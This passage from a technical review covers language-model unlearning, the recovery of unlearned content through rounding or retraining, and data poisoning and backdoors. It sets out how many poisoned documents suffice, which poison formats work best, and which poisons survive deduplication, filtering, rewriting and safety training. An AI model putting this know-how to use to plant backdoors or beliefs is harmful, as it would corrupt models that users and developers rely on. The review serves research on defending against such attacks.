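Anything that returns after rounding must therefore have been in the unlearned weights all along.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, found a similar recovery on the MUSE news articles, from about 13% of the original knowledge to 54%. The exact wording recovered less than the knowledge. For four unlearning methods that protect the model's usefulness, answer scores after rounding were 55% to 67% of the way from those of a model never trained on the articles to those of the original model, while wording scores were only 11% to 35% of the way. This is plausible if rounding restores only some of the bits, because reproducing a long passage word for word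 needs nearly all of them.

Their own method trains the model to keep text forgotten when sensitive weights shift slightly, and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. For one version of gradient ascent, this lowered the answer score after rounding from 50.1 to 28.3, below the 33.1 of a model never trained on the text. The score on retained text also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8. Although recovery is common, *KUDA* (2026) reports a method whose forgetting of hazardous knowledge held at both 8 and 4 bits, again with some loss of usefulness at 4 bits.

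Brief retraining can also bring back forgotten content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover such content when fine-tuned on separate, harmless data. A model trained from scratch without the content is a good control, because it should not recover the content from that data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that fine-tuning on unrelated data moved the weights partly back along the path they had taken during unlearning, which random drift doesn't explain well. Unlearning may even add to what a model stores, since *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn to suppress knowledge that stays in place.

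The order in which a model learned its training material also affects what unlearning removes. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on the same kinds of material in six orders, then unlearned one phrasing of an unsafe answer. In four cases only that phrasing became less likely, while in the other two a reworded version did as well. A developer therefore can't tell from the unlearning method alone whether it will remove just the wording or the meaning too.

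### Removing text before training

Deduplication reduces the number of copies in the training data instead of changing the model's weights. Cutting a passage from 1,000 copies to one should put it far below the repetition threshold, while facts stated in many different wordings keep most of their repetitions. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2022 that support this. Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data reproduced training text less often, and Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that such models were also much less vulnerable to attacks on private data.

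Deduplication suits text that is widely copied but useful to learn from, such as news reports and standard web pages. It is less effective against near-copies, which are harder to detect, and it can remove repetition that helps a model learn. In the MemSinks experiments, models that saw the children's stories only once predicted new stories less well than models that saw them repeatedly. The SoftDedup method therefore gives repeated text less weight instead of deleting it. Isolating memories in separate neurons could suit a small, valuable collection that a developer wants to repeat in training, if its copies are easy to match.

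Filtering removes every copy of a text before training, so it suits private records and books that the developer has no right to use. It is the most reliable way to meet the zero-information standard, because weights can't depend on text that never entered training. But a filter can miss quotations on other pages, and the model will still learn a book's plot from reviews. The developer also has to identify the text in advance. Scheduling sensitive text early in training is a weaker alternative. In the Hubble experiment, memorisation of planted passages weakened when no more copies followed.

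For requests to remove text that arrive after training, suppression may be enough if the developer runs the model on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune it. Suppression also suits famous speeches and poems, which a model should be able to quote on request but not copy into a new story. It is much weaker protection for a model with published weights, because anyone can round or retrain them.

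## Data poisoning

Data poisoning means adding documents to a model's training data to change how the model behaves. A poisoned model may misbehave all the time, for instance by favouring one company's products. If it misbehaves only when a particular phrase or topic appears in the prompt, it has a backdoor, and that phrase or topic is the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user whenever the question starts with a certain phrase. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the unwanted behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model answers correctly.

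Much training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. It seems natural that a larger corpus should drown out a fixed number of poisoned documents, but the allocation rule suggests otherwise. Suppose n documents share one rule, which takes c bits to store, including the bits needed to recognise the trigger. If knowing the rule saves s bits of log loss in each document, then

log loss saved per bit stored = n × s/c

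As an illustration, if storing a 100-bit rule reduces log loss by 10 bits in each of 250 poisoned documents, each stored bit reduces total log loss by 25 bits. A bit used to store wording that appears once reduces it by only 1 bit, so adding any amount of such text should not displace the rule.

### The 250-document experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smallest models on half as much text and on twice as much, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

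The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. At about 17.6 bits per token, the gibberish in 250 documents contains nearly 3 million bits. The model can learn the backdoor without memorising any of them, because it only has to learn that any token may follow the trigger.

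Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average log loss per token and rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

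Charts published by Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, show the backdoor emerging in the 600-million-parameter model after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the corpus was half, equal to or twice the standard size. In the two largest models, it began to emerge after about 100 to 125.

A second backdoor made Pythia 6.9B switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed the model's training with 0.1% to 5% poisoned text, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. Each example had less effect when a batch contained many of them, perhaps because the model needs several separate updates to learn the behaviour.

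Fine-tuning allowed a much wider range of data sizes. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers fitted the formula

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the total number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the β needed for 80% success by only about a sixth.

### Larger corpora and harder behaviours

The largest replication comes from *Gaperon* (2025), which describes French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Their developers planted one trigger for switching to French and another for switching to German. The triggers worked between 89.6% and 99.3% of the time, although the poisoned text made up at most 0.00005% of the tokens (no more than 2 million). Each model was trained with only one amount of poisoned text, so the results don't show the smallest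 amount that would work.

A more demanding backdoor needs far more than 250 documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the original training data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The trigger was supposed to make the agent issue a fixed harmful command. They drew 32 responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. These are the results for a rare trigger after all training:

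| Poisoned documents | Parameters | Training tokens | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.8% |

The rows with 50,000 documents fit neither a fixed-number rule nor a fixed-share rule. But each row is a single run, and chance strongly affects the results. When Hu and colleagues raised the poison to 0.1% of the tokens and trained the 4-billion-parameter model three times, the success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

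This backdoor takes more bits to store than one that can output any gibberish, because the harmful command has to come out exactly. Storage probably wasn't the main obstacle, though, because the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model recognised every book passage that appeared 256 times, and a command is much shorter than a passage. The agent also had to apply the rule in a chat format that the poisoned documents never used, and retain it through further training.

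A comparison of two kinds of poisoned document supports this explanation. Some stated the rule as a fact in varied prose, while others showed a model following it in conversation. With a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests and the same share of poisoned data, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time with the prose and 3.2% with the conversations. Both used the same trigger and command, so the number of bits in the command can't explain the difference. Varied wording had a similar benefit in Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies.

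### Dilution of backdoors and book passages

In the Hubble experiment, the same planted passages left a weaker memory when the corpus was five times as large. Much of the apparent conflict with the 250-document result comes from model size. Wei and colleagues compared corpora while holding the model's size fixed, whereas the main comparison by Souly and colleagues enlarged the model and the corpus together. Gu and colleagues found that the frequency a fact needs in order to be learned is inversely proportional to M^1.15, where M is the number of parameters. In a corpus of D tokens, this gives

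appearances needed ∝ D/M^1.15

If corpus size D grows in proportion to parameter count M, the number of poisoned documents needed is proportional to M^(−0.15), which is nearly constant. Poisoning a model with 13 billion parameters should take about 37% fewer documents than poisoning one with 600 million, roughly in line with Anthropic's charts. If the corpus is five times as large and the model stays the same size, the formula predicts that five times as many poisoned documents are needed.

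However, the formula also predicts that the 600-million-parameter model needs four times as many poisoned documents in its largest corpus as in its smallest, but the number hardly changed. The result for the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model conflicts with the formula too. It trained on at least 250 tokens per parameter, more than 12 times the standard ratio of Souly and colleagues, and still learned both triggers. Backdoors therefore seem to resist dilution better than passages do.

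One possible reason is that a simple backdoor takes fewer bits to store than a passage of text. A 1,000-character passage has roughly 750 residual bits at 3 bits per token, while the gibberish rule might take 100. Gradient descent stores only a limited number of bits at each appearance, as with Tan and colleagues' hidden numbers, so the model can learn a short rule in full after fewer appearances. An optimal encoder, by contrast, would not favour the rule for being short.

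A backdoor could also last because little other text competes with it. The words of a book passage appear in many other texts, but an artificial trigger appears almost nowhere else, so ordinary text seldom changes what the model predicts after it. But Hu and colleagues had far more success with a naturally occurring trigger than with a rare one, so rarity isn't always an advantage.

The success criterion is also lower for a backdoor because any gibberish counts, so a backdoor could weaken and still pass the test. The lower criterion can't be the whole explanation, because dilution in Hubble also affected the loss on planted passages, and that loss doesn't depend on an exact copy.

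Late exposure explains the least, because both studies spread the planted text throughout training. Neither set of models had a particular advantage from recent copies.

Existing models could help separate these explanations. Wei and colleagues planted biographies with details ranging from nationalities to long random identifiers. If the number of bits is what matters, the larger corpus should weaken memory of the identifiers more than memory of the nationalities. Their planted chats link usernames to personalities, and a username is a distinctive cue, much like a trigger. If such cues protect a memory, dilution should weaken these links less than it weakens equally short facts with ordinary cues.

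Researchers could test the formula on the same models. It predicts that the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens needs about half as many copies as the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The Gaperon models allow another comparison, because their developers planted 130 invented facts in the same corpus as the triggers and left the analysis for later work. If the models learned the triggers but not the equally frequent facts, corpus size alone could not explain the difference.

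### Poisoning beliefs

Poisoning can change a model's opinions through a claim that many sentences share, without relying on any particular sentence. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* with pairs of rival companies. For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured one company for different reasons, and planted 40 of them repeatedly in the training data. They used the other 20 to test how often the model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring that company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data preferred the chosen company 52% to 55% of the time.

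The researchers describe the dose as a share of the training tokens, but every model had about 40 training tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens is easy to work out. Models with very different shares can then be compared at nearly equal numbers:

| Parameters | Share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
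| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The larger model's corpus was 11 times as large, yet similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects. Here too, the number of poisoned tokens therefore predicts the effect better than their share of the corpus. But the model and the corpus again grew together, so the formula based on Gu and colleagues' threshold would give almost the same result.

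The share of poisoned text is a more natural measure when the aim is to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates this share to the rise in perplexity on clean text, which averages the damage over all kinds of prediction instead of testing for one hidden rule.

### Deduplication, filtering and rewriting

Deduplication can stop a poison that repeats one long text exactly, but it does little against a rule or claim spread across many different documents. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used had different openings and different random tokens, so a search for identical documents would find nothing to remove. Graf and colleagues simulated adding poisoned comments to web pages and found that document-level deduplication did not change how many comments survived, because the pages differed in everything except the comment.

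Quality filters removed most of those pages, but not because of the poison. About 5.5% of the pages with poisoned comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. Filters also have to be very thorough if a small number of poisoned documents is enough to create a backdoor. If 250 are enough and 10,000 reach a filter, it has to catch more than 97.5% of them.

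Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how often four kinds of poison survived this:

| Poison | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

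Rewriting is a form of lossy compression in which distortion is the change in meaning. A paraphrase usually drops random characters and meaningless triggers, because they add nothing to a page's meaning, but keeps a clearly stated opinion. In the third row, the harmful content survived in 70% of the documents, but the model can't learn a backdoor from it without the trigger.

A similar difference affects the search for backdoors in a finished model. One scanner samples text freely from the model to find memorised poison that could reveal the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this approach on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, and only one of 512 samples was related to it. The paper therefore compared the suspect model with another model, which made the one relevant sample stand out.

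### Later training

Continued training on clean text can weaken a backdoor, just as it weakened Hubble's memorization of planted passages. In Pythia, the German backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data. In Llama 3.1 8B, a backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning almost disappeared after the model trained on enough clean examples.

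The compression view doesn't predict whether a backdoor will survive safety training. It can estimate how much storage a rule needs and how much the rule reduces log loss, but safety training rewards different behaviour and may never include the trigger. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching models to answer German questions in English, which directly opposed their German backdoor. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and longer training nearly eliminated it in Pythia.

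Model size had opposite effects in two other studies. When Graf and colleagues gave their models ordinary instruction training, the largest kept less than 15% of the shift in preference caused by the highest dose of poison, while the smallest kept about 40%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept more. With the naturally occurring trigger, the backdoor's final success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. In the largest model, clean training that taught it to act as an agent even raised the success rate from 30.2% to 92.0%.

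A backdoor that almost never appears may still be in the weights. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) started with models that showed the planted behaviour in at most 0.2% of responses. Reinforcement learning on clean data raised that rate to between 40% and 98% on prompts like those in training, because the behaviour happened to earn higher rewards. When the earlier training contained less poison, the same procedure did not restore the backdoor.
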